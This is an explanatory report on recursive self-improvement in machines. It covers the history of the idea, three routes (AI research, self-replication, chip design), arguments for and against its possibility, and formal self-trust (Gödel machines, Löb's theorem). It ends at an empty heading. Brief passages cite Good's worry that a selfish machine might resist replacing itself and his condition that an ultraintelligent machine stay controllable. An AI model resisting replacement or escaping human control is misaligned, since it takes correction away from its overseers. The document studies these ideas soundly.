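# Three paths to recursive self-improvement in machines: intelligence first, self-replication first, and software-designed chips

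## What it means for a machine to redesign itself

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which each improvement to a system raises its ability to make the next one. Computer scientists mostly use the term for an AI program that becomes good enough at AI research to produce a better AI program, which in turn produces a better one. But the idea also applies to other machines. A machine that builds copies of itself, with small differences between the copies, might improve over many generations without anyone designing the improvements, as living things have. Software that designs computer chips might later run on those chips and use the extra speed to design the next ones.

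Recursive self-improvement was speculative for most of its history. Yampolskiy (2015) knew of no working example when he wrote *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Partial versions existed by 2026, when AI companies were using their own systems to write much of the code and run many of the experiments behind the next systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that, by this standard, "we are not there yet".

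### Early statements of the idea

In a December 1949 lecture, not published until 1966, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines that build other machines have a critical size. Below it, they can make only things simpler than themselves, and above it, the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, started from intelligence instead. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" once people could use a machine to design a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed to educate such a machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. People still quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent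 Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition, though Gizmodo printed it.

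In September 1966, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that to start improving itself, a program would need a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but once people had written one with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage.

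### Models, agents and chips

In AI, a *model* is a very large mathematical function. It combines input data, such as a passage of text, with billions of stored numbers, called *weights*, to produce an output, such as the next word. Developers set the weights through *training* rather than by hand. A program runs the model on one example after another, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by Google DeepMind researchers, describes the usual sequence. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of human-made data, then adjust it in several further stages, for instance by rewarding it for completing tasks, and then freeze the weights. The model therefore doesn't rewrite itself while in use, and a person or a program has to run more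 training to change its weights.

An *AI agent* is a model together with software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. While a chatbot can suggest a repair to a faulty program, an agent can also open the file, make the repair, run the tests and try again if they fail.

All of this runs on *chips*, small pieces of silicon that can hold many billions of tiny switches. A *chip design* is the full description of a chip, from what its circuits compute to where each component and wire sits. Engineers write the logic in a specialised programming language. Design software then translates it into components, arranges and connects them, and checks the result for errors. Sending the finished design to the factory is called *tape-out*. The work usually spans several companies. For example,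 Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits.

*Effective compute* combines hardware and software in one measure, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A laboratory that halves the calculations its training needs gains as much as it would by doubling its chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a factor of ten a year, though each number is quite uncertain. Such growth does not prove RSI, because it went on for years while people did nearly all the research.

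### Changing, improving, and getting better at improving

Software can change itself without becoming more capable. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code as they spread so that security programs won't recognise them, but the new version does exactly what the old one did. Yampolskiy classes this as *self-modification*, the lowest of three levels.

A spam filter that adjusts its own cut-off score whenever a user corrects a mistake is an example of ordinary *self-improvement*. It catches more spam over time, but its programmers wrote the rule for adjusting the score, and that rule never improves. The gains also dwindle as the score approaches its best value.

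In recursive self-improvement (RSI), a machine's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. Suppose a program speeds up other programs by trying out edits, and after 1,000 attempts it finds a useful edit to its own search method. If the new method is better at picking promising edits, the next useful one might take 800 attempts and the one after that 640. These numbers are invented, but a similar decline in the number of attempts per useful edit would be a sign of RSI.

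A program can modify its own code without redesigning itself. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Applied to itself, it might gain 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. It would run faster but still use the same techniques. Yampolskiy also excludes adding memory, since the system would only be doing more of what it did before. To count, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

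Yampolskiy also requires more of RSI than the definition given at the start. He expects the improvements to grow larger over time, and whole algorithms to be replaced by completely different ones more than once. This makes acceleration part of the definition, though only evidence can settle whether progress accelerates. Self-improvement can also slow down. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, trained on games it played against itself, and as it got better, so did the games it trained on. It reached superhuman strength while its underlying design stayed fixed. Genewein and colleagues cite it as an example both of a system that improved itself in this way and of how such loops level off.

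Games are also convenient because the score shows whether the new version is better. For a narrow task, speed or error rate can serve the same purpose. A general-purpose system is harder to judge, as Yampolskiy points out, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Minsky's second requirement, that the program recognise an improvement, is therefore hard to meet for general-purpose systems, which interest people most.

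### Who makes the changes, and to what

RSI is *direct* when the system makes every change itself and *indirect* when people or other machines do part of the work. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the direct kind as a person telling an AI system to make a better version of itself and the system doing so with no further help. Clark thinks it more likely than not that such a system will exist by the end of 2028.

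AI has helped design AI for years, as Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) noted, but with people still in the loop. For example, with each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But people chose the task and set the measure of success in advance. According to Anthropic, large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal.

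Yampolskiy doubted in 2015 that such mixed teams counted as self-improvement, because the human scientists in them don't change. This objection weakens as humans do a smaller share of the work. Everyday usage has become very loose. For example, the programmer Simon Willison uses the label "recursive-self-improvement" on his weblog for a remark guessing at why OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher had jumped (Willison, 2026). People who announce that RSI has begun nearly always mean the indirect kind.

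A system can either edit itself or build a successor and stay as it is. AI companies build successors, since a new model typically comes from a new round of training. In 1962, Good warned that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, draws the same distinction in current terms. "Easy RSI" is GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch. "Hard RSI" is GPT-5 changing its own internal structure while keeping everything stored in its weights, including its memories and goals. The poster suspects that this may be impossible for neural networks, which include all the current leading systems. One reply objected that the two are closer to points on a continuum, because AI coding tools already write most of the code used to improve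 those tools.

A program that rewrites itself often enough will keep hardly any of its original code, and Yampolskiy asks what "self" could then refer to. He suggests reading "recursive self-improvement" as recursive *source-code* improvement. Genewein and colleagues use "self" to mean only that the process acts on itself. Their reading is more useful here because it also includes machines that copy themselves. In that case, no individual machine has to change, and any improvement occurs across generations.

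### Three places to start

A loop of this kind could start in at least three places. This report divides the subject by starting point for convenience, but the division is not an established one, and a real system might well combine starting points.

The *intelligence-first route* starts from a program that can do AI research. The program uses computing power and data to produce better software, which may be a more efficient training method or a complete successor. It redesigns only software, so the chips can stay the same. Most writing on RSI and most current effort at AI companies concern this route.

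On the *self-replication-first route*, a machine copies itself before it has much intelligence. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes von Neumann's classic scheme, which centres on a constructor that can build any machine whose blueprints it receives. Given the blueprints of the whole apparatus, along with energy and parts, it builds more machines like itself, each with its own copy of the blueprints. Occasionally a copy contains a change. If the change leaves the copying machinery intact, the offspring inherit it, which, according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, makes evolution possible. The redesign happens in the blueprints, through variation and selection, without a designer.

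Self-replicating machines need not be physical. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin distinguish logical self-reproduction, which happens in software, from physical self-reproduction, which happens in hardware, and trace the first working examples of both to the mid-twentieth century. Self-copying may not amount to recursive self-improvement, because a machine that copies itself faster gives selection more variants to work on but does not become better at design.

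The *chip route* starts with software that turns a specification into a finished chip design, which a factory then manufactures. The loop closes when the design software runs on the new chips and does better work than it did on the old ones. Yampolskiy would expect little from this route alone, since he thinks better hardware mainly makes a system faster and only new algorithms can improve its ability to improve. This distinction is too sharp for present-day AI, where faster chips let a company train larger and more capable models. Genewein and colleagues count AI-assisted chip design among the weak loops that are arguably already running, along with the automatic tuning of training settings.

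The published division closest to these three routes is in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought separates a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop, and expects AI to take them over in that order. The software loop corresponds to the intelligence-first route. The chip technology loop is broader than the chip route because it covers all the research done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, including research on manufacturing methods. In the chip production loop, robots do all the work of making chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. Forethought has no replication-first route. Its robots can build more robots, but they arrive after AI has taken over the research, whereas von Neumann's machine would copy itself without understanding anything.

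## Whether a system can build something more capable than itself

Most manufacturing systems are more complicated than their products, as a bicycle factory is far more complicated than a bicycle. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) instead requires a system to build something more capable than itself. Many people suspect that this is impossible, because they think a maker must already have any ability it puts into its product. This is the *bootstrapping puzzle*, named after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Several writers have tried to prove that RSI is impossible. None has succeeded, although some of their arguments set limits on what self-improvement could achieve.

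### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann approached the question by comparing machines with living things. The machines of his day made only things simpler than themselves, while organisms reproduce and, over many generations, give rise to more complex organisms. He proposed that a critical size, measured as a minimum number of parts, separates the two cases. Below that size, each generation is simpler than the last until the line dies out. Above it, a machine can build another at least as complex as itself.

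He never calculated the threshold, and he had no precise measure of complexity. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reprints his explanation that by "complication" he meant "the potentiality to do things". In this sense, a small device that performs difficult tasks is more complex than a huge heap of gears. His threshold was therefore about capability, whereas in some later arguments complexity means the length of a description.

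According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann called self-replication alone trivial, since crystals achieve it without becoming more complex. He wanted to find the minimum complexity at which natural selection could start to work. His solution was a stored description, or blueprint, that each machine copies for its offspring. Changes in this description can make later machines more complex.

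*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* addresses part of this question with a proof. It gives each machine a "generation rank" and shows that, in most cases, the rank falls from parent to descendant and never recovers. A machine can avoid this decline if and only if its rank reaches a certain threshold.

The number of parts a machine needs also depends on its surroundings. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin point out that no machine copies itself unaided, and that the more its environment does, the simpler the machine can be. Von Neumann's design has hundreds of thousands of parts, while the self-copying blocks that Lionel Penrose built in the 1950s have only a few. Similarly, a program that can use existing compilers, code libraries and tests should be able to start out much simpler than one that has to create them.

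Von Neumann's work removes the objection in principle, because it describes a machine that can produce something more complex than itself. That doesn't mean a particular machine will do so. Von Neumann wrote that the process could become explosive only "if properly arranged".

### Learning programs that ran out of steam

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an intelligent program directly. He proposed writing a "child machine" instead and educating it. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, puts the effort of educating it at less than 1% of that of direct programming. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found AI as a field, listed self-improvement among its seven topics.

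Hall describes the next fifty years as a series of disappointments. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and general programs gained new abilities only when someone programmed them. The closest attempts, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well for a while and then stalled. Automatic programming, the attempt to make programs write programs, was an active field until about 1980 and then largely disappeared. Many researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement in machines was an illusion, and called belief in it the *bootstrap fallacy*.

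If sustained self-improvement requires some minimum capability, every program below that level will stall, no matter how many people try. The past failures could therefore mean either that no such level exists or that nobody had reached it, so they are weaker evidence against sustained self-improvement than they seem. Hall accepts that many particular learning machines could not improve indefinitely, but considers it an open question whether this is true of all possible machines.

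One of his reasons for caution is also out of date. In 2007, he expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was so undeveloped. Programming has since become one of the things AI does best.

Yet many self-improvement loops stall. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. The gains level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often do worse after revising their own reasoning. A similar problem in training is *model collapse*, in which models trained on text from earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. Systems that do better, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a language model, depend on external tests.

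These stalled loops lack a reliable way to tell a better version from a worse one, which AlphaZero got from the results of its games.

### The compiler that speeds itself up

The optimising compiler described earlier gains very little after its first pass. Suppose engineers run it on its own source code and get a version that is 20% faster, then use that version to compile the source code again. An optimising compiler must not change what a program does, so the faster version produces the same output as the slower one, and the second gain should be zero.

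Yampolskiy gives 3% for the second pass. A small gain like this can happen if the compiler looks for speed-ups until a time limit, because the faster version searches further in that time and finds a few more. Each gain is then a fraction *k* of the one before, here 3% divided by the first pass's 20%, or 0.15. The third pass adds about 0.45% and the fourth 0.07%. The total levels off at about 24%, however many passes the engineers run. If *k* were 1, every pass would add another 20%, and after ten passes the compiler would be about six times as fast.

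In recursive self-improvement, each improvement has to help the system find the next one. A compiler with a time limit can find more improvements if it runs faster, but this effect is too weak to sustain the process.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compares the compiler to a one-off investment. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Annual income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If someone instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holding grows by 4% a year, to more than $700,000 after fifty years.

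A well-known argument for RSI depends on the same kind of feedback. The philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, repeating the step will eventually lead to superintelligence. Yampolskiy notes that Chalmers assumes an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Without this assumption, the total improvement could be small even if every generation were better than the last, as it is for the compiler.

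### Whether a system can contain a model of itself

To redesign itself, a system would seem to need a model of itself. But the model is part of the system, so the model would have to contain a model of itself, and so on forever. In Yampolskiy's description of this regress, a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves none to record the result. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory becomes part of the system and has to be modelled too.

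But a system can redesign itself without such a complete model. A program can store its own source code, which usually takes up little of the available memory. A program can even print its source code without reading it from a file, and programmers call such a program a *quine*. It consists of some instructions and a block of text that describes them. The program uses the text twice, once to print the instructions and once to print the text itself, so the text never has to contain a copy of itself. Von Neumann's stored description ends the regress in the same way for a physical machine that copies itself.

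The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable operation on programs, some program carries out that operation on its own code. Zhang and colleagues use this result, called the second recursion theorem, to construct a program that simulates its own code and can then modify it. They find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves.

Yampolskiy also points out that a system may be unable to predict its own behaviour without running. This rules out some shortcuts, but the system can still copy its code, change the copy and run it on test problems. The regress comes back only if each copy must also build and test another copy.

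Storing the code is also easier than understanding it. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and Yampolskiy suggests that any system complex enough for RSI may likewise be too complex to understand itself. A system might even understand itself at first but lose this ability as it grows. For example, if each rewrite makes a program 10% better at understanding code but makes its own code 20% harder to understand, the program falls further behind with every rewrite. Swapping the two percentages reverses the result. No general argument shows which case is more likely.

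In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 post to the SL4 mailing list, Mahoney estimates that about 10 million bits of genetic information produce a human brain that can learn a billion bits. He concludes that people are not too limited to understand their own code. But being able to store the code doesn't guarantee understanding it. Yampolskiy notes that people have access to their DNA and still don't know how it gives rise to intelligence. Full understanding may not be necessary, since AI developers often improve a model by changing how they train it and measuring the result, without knowing what every weight does.

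### The argument from contradiction

If an agent could reliably produce a more intelligent one, Mahoney wrote in his list of arguments against RSI, "it would already be that smart". Yampolskiy later set out a similar argument as a proof by contradiction:

1. Let R be a program that cannot solve some problem X.
2. Suppose that R rewrites its own code, and that the new version solves X.
3. The rewriting was then a step in solving X, and R took that step.
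4. R could therefore solve X after all, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The mistake is that "cannot" changes meaning between the first step and the last. In the first step, it naturally reads as "cannot solve X as it is now, in the time available". The last step shows only that R can solve X eventually, if it is first allowed time to rebuild itself, which is compatible with the first step.

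Suppose R needs 1,000 hours to solve a typical problem of a certain kind. It spends 100 hours writing a new version, which needs one hour per problem. With a deadline of 50 hours, R can't solve one problem, while the new version can solve 50. Solving 100 problems would take R 100,000 hours, but building the new version and using it would take 200. In one sense R could solve all of these problems from the beginning, but most people would still call the new version far more capable.

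The argument would also rule out things that happen all the time. A student who can't read French today could never learn it, since learning French would be part of reading it. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky dismisses the argument as the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". In *Building Something Smarter* (2008), he observes that people have already made things better than themselves. Chess programs, a narrow example, easily beat the people who wrote them.

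Still, if R receives no outside information and has unlimited time and memory, no descendant can reach an answer that R could not eventually reach by building that descendant. RSI in a sealed system can therefore change how soon and with what resources the system finds answers, but not which answers it can reach in principle.

### The information bound

Another argument for impossibility is based on a program's *Kolmogorov complexity*, also called algorithmic information. This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe it is to list the results.

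Mahoney offered as an argument against RSI that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. This is nearly right. If a program P runs without input and outputs a program Q, then

K(Q) ≤ K(P) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. To see why, take the shortest description of P and add the instruction "run this program and print what it outputs". The result is a complete description of Q, and c is the length of the added instruction.

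Without the constant, the claim is false. In a reply on the same mailing list, McCabe (2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc. A machine builds copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than the last. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many can have a complexity no greater than that of the first. So some machine must eventually build one more complex than itself. The added complexity is useless, because only the model number has changed.

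If every rewrite could add c bits, many rewrites might still add a lot. Mahoney found a tighter limit for a sequence of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, in which each program outputs a successor that does better at the same numerical goal. As Yampolskiy reports, Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program is at most O(log n), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of the logarithm of n. Given P₁, we can specify Pₙ with only the number n and a fixed instruction to run the first program, then each output in turn, until the nth program appears. Written in binary, n takes about 20 digits for the millionth program and 40 for the trillionth.

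Yampolskiy takes this to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But the result applies to much more than self-improvement. In a message that Denis (2008) quotes, Mahoney conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose output would improve if it ran longer. Long calculations can be very useful even though they add hardly any algorithmic information.

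### Why information is not capability

Algorithmic information, or Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't measure what a system can do. A file of random noise has about as much of it as a file of its size can have, but can't do anything. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, a rough estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of a competition among them. The winner could be far more sophisticated than its ancestors, but it would have no more algorithmic information than the program, because the program already specifies it. McCabe makes a similar point about hardware, noting that a billion computers have little more algorithmic information than one but can do far more work.

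The bound does firmly limit a system's ability to solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this for every other program. A program can do it correctly for all programs up to a certain length, but that length cannot be much greater than the program's own complexity. Yudkowsky argues that a system needs a certain amount of information to solve the problem for longer programs, but having that information does not mean that it can solve them, since random bits add information too. He therefore rejects the inference that adding information to a system makes it better at mathematics.

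The bound also leaves out computing time, which can turn a short program into a skilled one. Suppose two players start with 21 counters and take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last one wins. A program given only these rules keeps a table of winning and losing piles and plays against itself, at first choosing moves at random. It soon records that a player facing one, two or three counters can win at once. A player facing four must lose, because every move leaves the opponent with one, two or three. Five, six and seven are therefore winning piles, since the player can leave four. After enough games, the table shows that every multiple of four is a losing pile.

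The program now wins every game in which it moves first, by taking one counter and then always leaving a multiple of four. The original random player would have won at most one such game in 243 against a perfect opponent. The program's learning procedure built the table from the rules alone. By the measure used in the information bound, the program barely changed between the first game and the last.

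Chess and Go are too large for such a table, but AlphaZero gained its skill from self-play in a similar way. Code that trains on one game and code that trains on a hundred million could differ only in the number of games, which takes 27 bits to write in binary. With a fixed source of simulated randomness, the information bound would allow a difference of little more than those 27 bits, yet the player trained on a hundred million games would beat the player trained on one.

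The inequality also changes if a program reads some data x, because the limit becomes K(P) + K(x) + c. As McCabe points out, the input to any real device is hugely complex. Der Spiegel (2026) notes that AI models have so far improved only with external input, such as training data. The bound therefore does little to limit the systems that AI companies build.

The argument applies fully only to sealed systems, which use no information beyond what they had at the start. Mahoney eventually limited RSI to such systems, in the message that Denis quotes. This excludes machine learning and evolution, although he thought that the computer-aided design of faster computers might count. If someone tosses a coin out of sight, a sealed system cannot know the result, and neither can any successor it builds. Facts about the world have to come from observation, so an AI that wants to design a better battery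 will probably need experiments. But in *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that a system with enough memory could imagine every observation it might make and how it would respond, so it would seldom learn any mathematics from observation that it could not have worked out alone.

### Hall's universal level of learning

Even if a system can build a better one, the process might stop after a few steps. Hall asked whether there is a level of learning ability from which a program could improve itself without limit. He called this *universality*, by analogy with universal computers, which can do any calculation another computer can, given enough time and memory.

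People might create a human-level AI, and that AI might create another, without either being able to build something more capable. Greater speed alone would not overcome this limit. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, faster hardware would let the same software work 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second and write one in two or three hours, but there might still be ideas it could never grasp.

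The case against universality starts with animals such as crows, dolphins and chimpanzees, which learn only up to a point. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. Humans may have a limit too. Children, for example, learn language in well-defined phases, and then the process ends. No known intelligence has improved itself in a runaway fashion, so Hall grants that the burden of proof is on those who think it possible.

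Learning theory provides another objection. Every learner needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. A program that assumes its data lie on a straight line can work out the line from two points, but it will never learn a curve. If the program allows every curve instead, it needs much more data to choose between them. If learning faster always means learning fewer kinds of pattern, no learner could be both quick enough to be useful and able to learn every kind.

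Hall cites Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, in favour of universality. It considers all the programs that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and can detect any regularity in any data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but computers can approximate it, and Hall knows of no barrier at which the approximations must stop improving. A fixed limit is therefore not inevitable, though a practical program may still be unable to keep improving.

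Evolution, a more concrete case, searches among possible designs, as the stalled learning programs did, and each new level of complexity gives it more possibilities to search. Hall writes that this growth should have stopped evolution at single-celled life. It did not, so there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and programmers might be able to copy it.

Hall also points to Neanderthals, whose brains were about 10% larger than those of modern humans but whose tools hardly changed for 100,000 years. He thinks only a difference in kind, a general ability to learn, can explain why modern humans did so much better. This is one of his weaker arguments, because differences in language or in the size of social groups might also explain the gap, and Hall acknowledges that nobody knows whether Neanderthals had language.

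Hall finds an argument about the scientific community most convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and get stuck in their ways, but the community continues after they die, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. The community can also get around the problem of inductive bias. Most people may have the wrong bias for a problem, but someone may eventually have the right one, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift against the accepted view. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. That community could then achieve universal learning without any individual machine being more intelligent than a person.

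The record of modern science is strong evidence that a group can learn things that none of its members could learn alone. It is weaker evidence for improvement without limit. Modern science is only a few centuries old, and in that time the number of scientists has grown enormously and their instruments have become much better, so its record doesn't show how far a community could get by improving its methods alone. Scientists also learn constantly from experiments, so their success is little evidence of what a system sealed off from the outside world could do.

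Hall concluded that universality is possible but that the average person may fall just short of it. He suggested that unlimited self-improvement would take a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist, and would therefore start more slowly than many people imagined. But software is easy to copy, so once one such AI existed, the size of the community would depend mainly on how many computers were available.

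### Limits from complexity theory

Some limits apply to every computer, however it came about. Yampolskiy lists physical limits on speed, memory and energy, and problems that no program can solve in general, such as the halting problem. Other problems, such as checkers, are already completely solved, so more intelligence can't improve on the solution. These limits put a ceiling on self-improvement, but they don't prevent a system below the ceiling from building a better one. Yampolskiy thinks present systems are probably very far from the ceiling.

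He also bases an argument on whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they do, Yampolskiy argues, some problems will always be solvable only approximately, and better solutions will have to come from more hardware rather than more intelligence.

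Work on a problem called 3-SAT shows that this claim is too strong. The task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

In 1999, the computer scientist Uwe Schöning published a method that reduces the computation needed through a better idea rather than new hardware. It makes many short random searches, about (4/3)ⁿ in the worst case for n variables, which is roughly 3 × 10¹² for 100 variables.

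Whether P equals NP remains open. A better algorithm can greatly reduce the work on a hard problem and still be much slower than polynomial time. With 1,000 variables, Schöning's method could need about 10¹²⁵ searches, which is vastly fewer than the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible combinations but still far too many for any existing computer.

Complexity theory is also less relevant to designing AI than the list of hard problems suggests. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that one version of deciding how to divide thinking time among several problems is *NP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. But the proof is about finding the best division in the worst case, and a system can improve by using any division better than the one it had.

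A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in NP, even when finding one is hard. Nobody has a comparable check for whether one general-purpose AI is more capable than another. According to Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, and Yampolskiy gives being very intelligent as an example of such a property. A designer needs to judge only the programs it has built, and it can test them, but no set of tests covers every situation a general-purpose system might face.

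## Whether a system can trust its own redesign

A program that has written a new version of itself still has to decide whether to switch to it. The new version might be worse in ways that appear only later, or it might pursue different goals. After the switch, the old version is no longer running, so it can't correct a mistake. Logicians have mostly looked to formal proof as a safeguard, while AI developers rely on testing.

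### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites of either piece. It works as follows:

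1. Programmers supply axioms, statements that the machine takes as true. These describe its hardware, the cost of each instruction, what is known about its environment, its own initial code and its goal, which is typically to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The code can contain its own description for the same reason that a quine can print itself.
2. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs and propose rewrites, and it gives the shorter programs more time.
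3. It looks for a proof that switching to a proposed rewrite at a certain moment has a higher expected reward than keeping the present code and searching further.
4. When it finds such a proof, it makes the switch. The rewrite can replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 stops the machine from accepting the first small gain. Suppose a rewrite would raise the reward by 10% but delete the proof searcher, which would have found a way to double the reward an hour later. Searching further is better, so if the axioms are true, there is no proof in favour of the rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, its goal and its initial search method. He assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the argument needs them to be true, because consistent axioms can imply falsehoods.

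Under the same rule, the machine can change its goal only if the new goal is provably better by the standard of the old one. But the rule allows rewrites that make the machine less intelligent. If the environment rewards only repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the best rewrite may delete most of the software.

Some of the proofs would be easy. Doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is clearly worthwhile if the change takes a negligible share of the machine's life. The machine can prove that the change increases its expected reward without calculating the exact expected reward in either case.

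Nobody has run a Gödel machine at a useful scale, partly because the search would take so long. In Schmidhuber's example, programs are written in a language with K possible instructions, and a program of length *l* gets about K⁻ˡ of the search time. With 16 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁴. If it needs a million steps to write out its proof, the whole search takes about 10³⁰ steps, or nearly 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. A theorem prover that had learned which proofs were promising could be far faster.

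The axioms are a more lasting problem, because the machine can prove only that a rewrite helps in the environment they describe, and nobody has a complete formal description of, say, a hospital. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include probabilities, so that the proofs concern expected reward. Bill Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that these probabilities are assumptions, which makes proofs about the world no more reliable than statistical estimates. His objection is weaker for claims about code alone, such as the claim that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as the old one.

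The machine also has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, who thinks people can't do much in such cases either. But AI developers improve their models all the time without proofs. According to Zhang and colleagues, current self-improving systems use statistical estimates or benchmark scores instead of proofs. That includes systems named after Schmidhuber's design, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

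### Löb's theorem

Relying on proof creates a deeper problem when the new version will also act on proofs, because the old version must then trust proofs it hasn't seen. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits this kind of trust.

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P", and □P for the arithmetical statement that a proof of P in T exists. Löb's theorem is:

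If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only when T can already prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts T would accept that implication for every P. Suppose P is "0 = 1". If T could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, then T would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't rule out, by its own methods, that it will one day prove a falsehood.

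The derivation uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves L, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. A computer can check any proof step by step, so T also proves that T proves L. Putting this together with L, T proves P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Suppose T also proves □P → P. Then T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is just what L states, so T proves L.
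5. By step 1, T therefore proves P.

The result also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences like L. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy depend on these logics.

### The tiling problem

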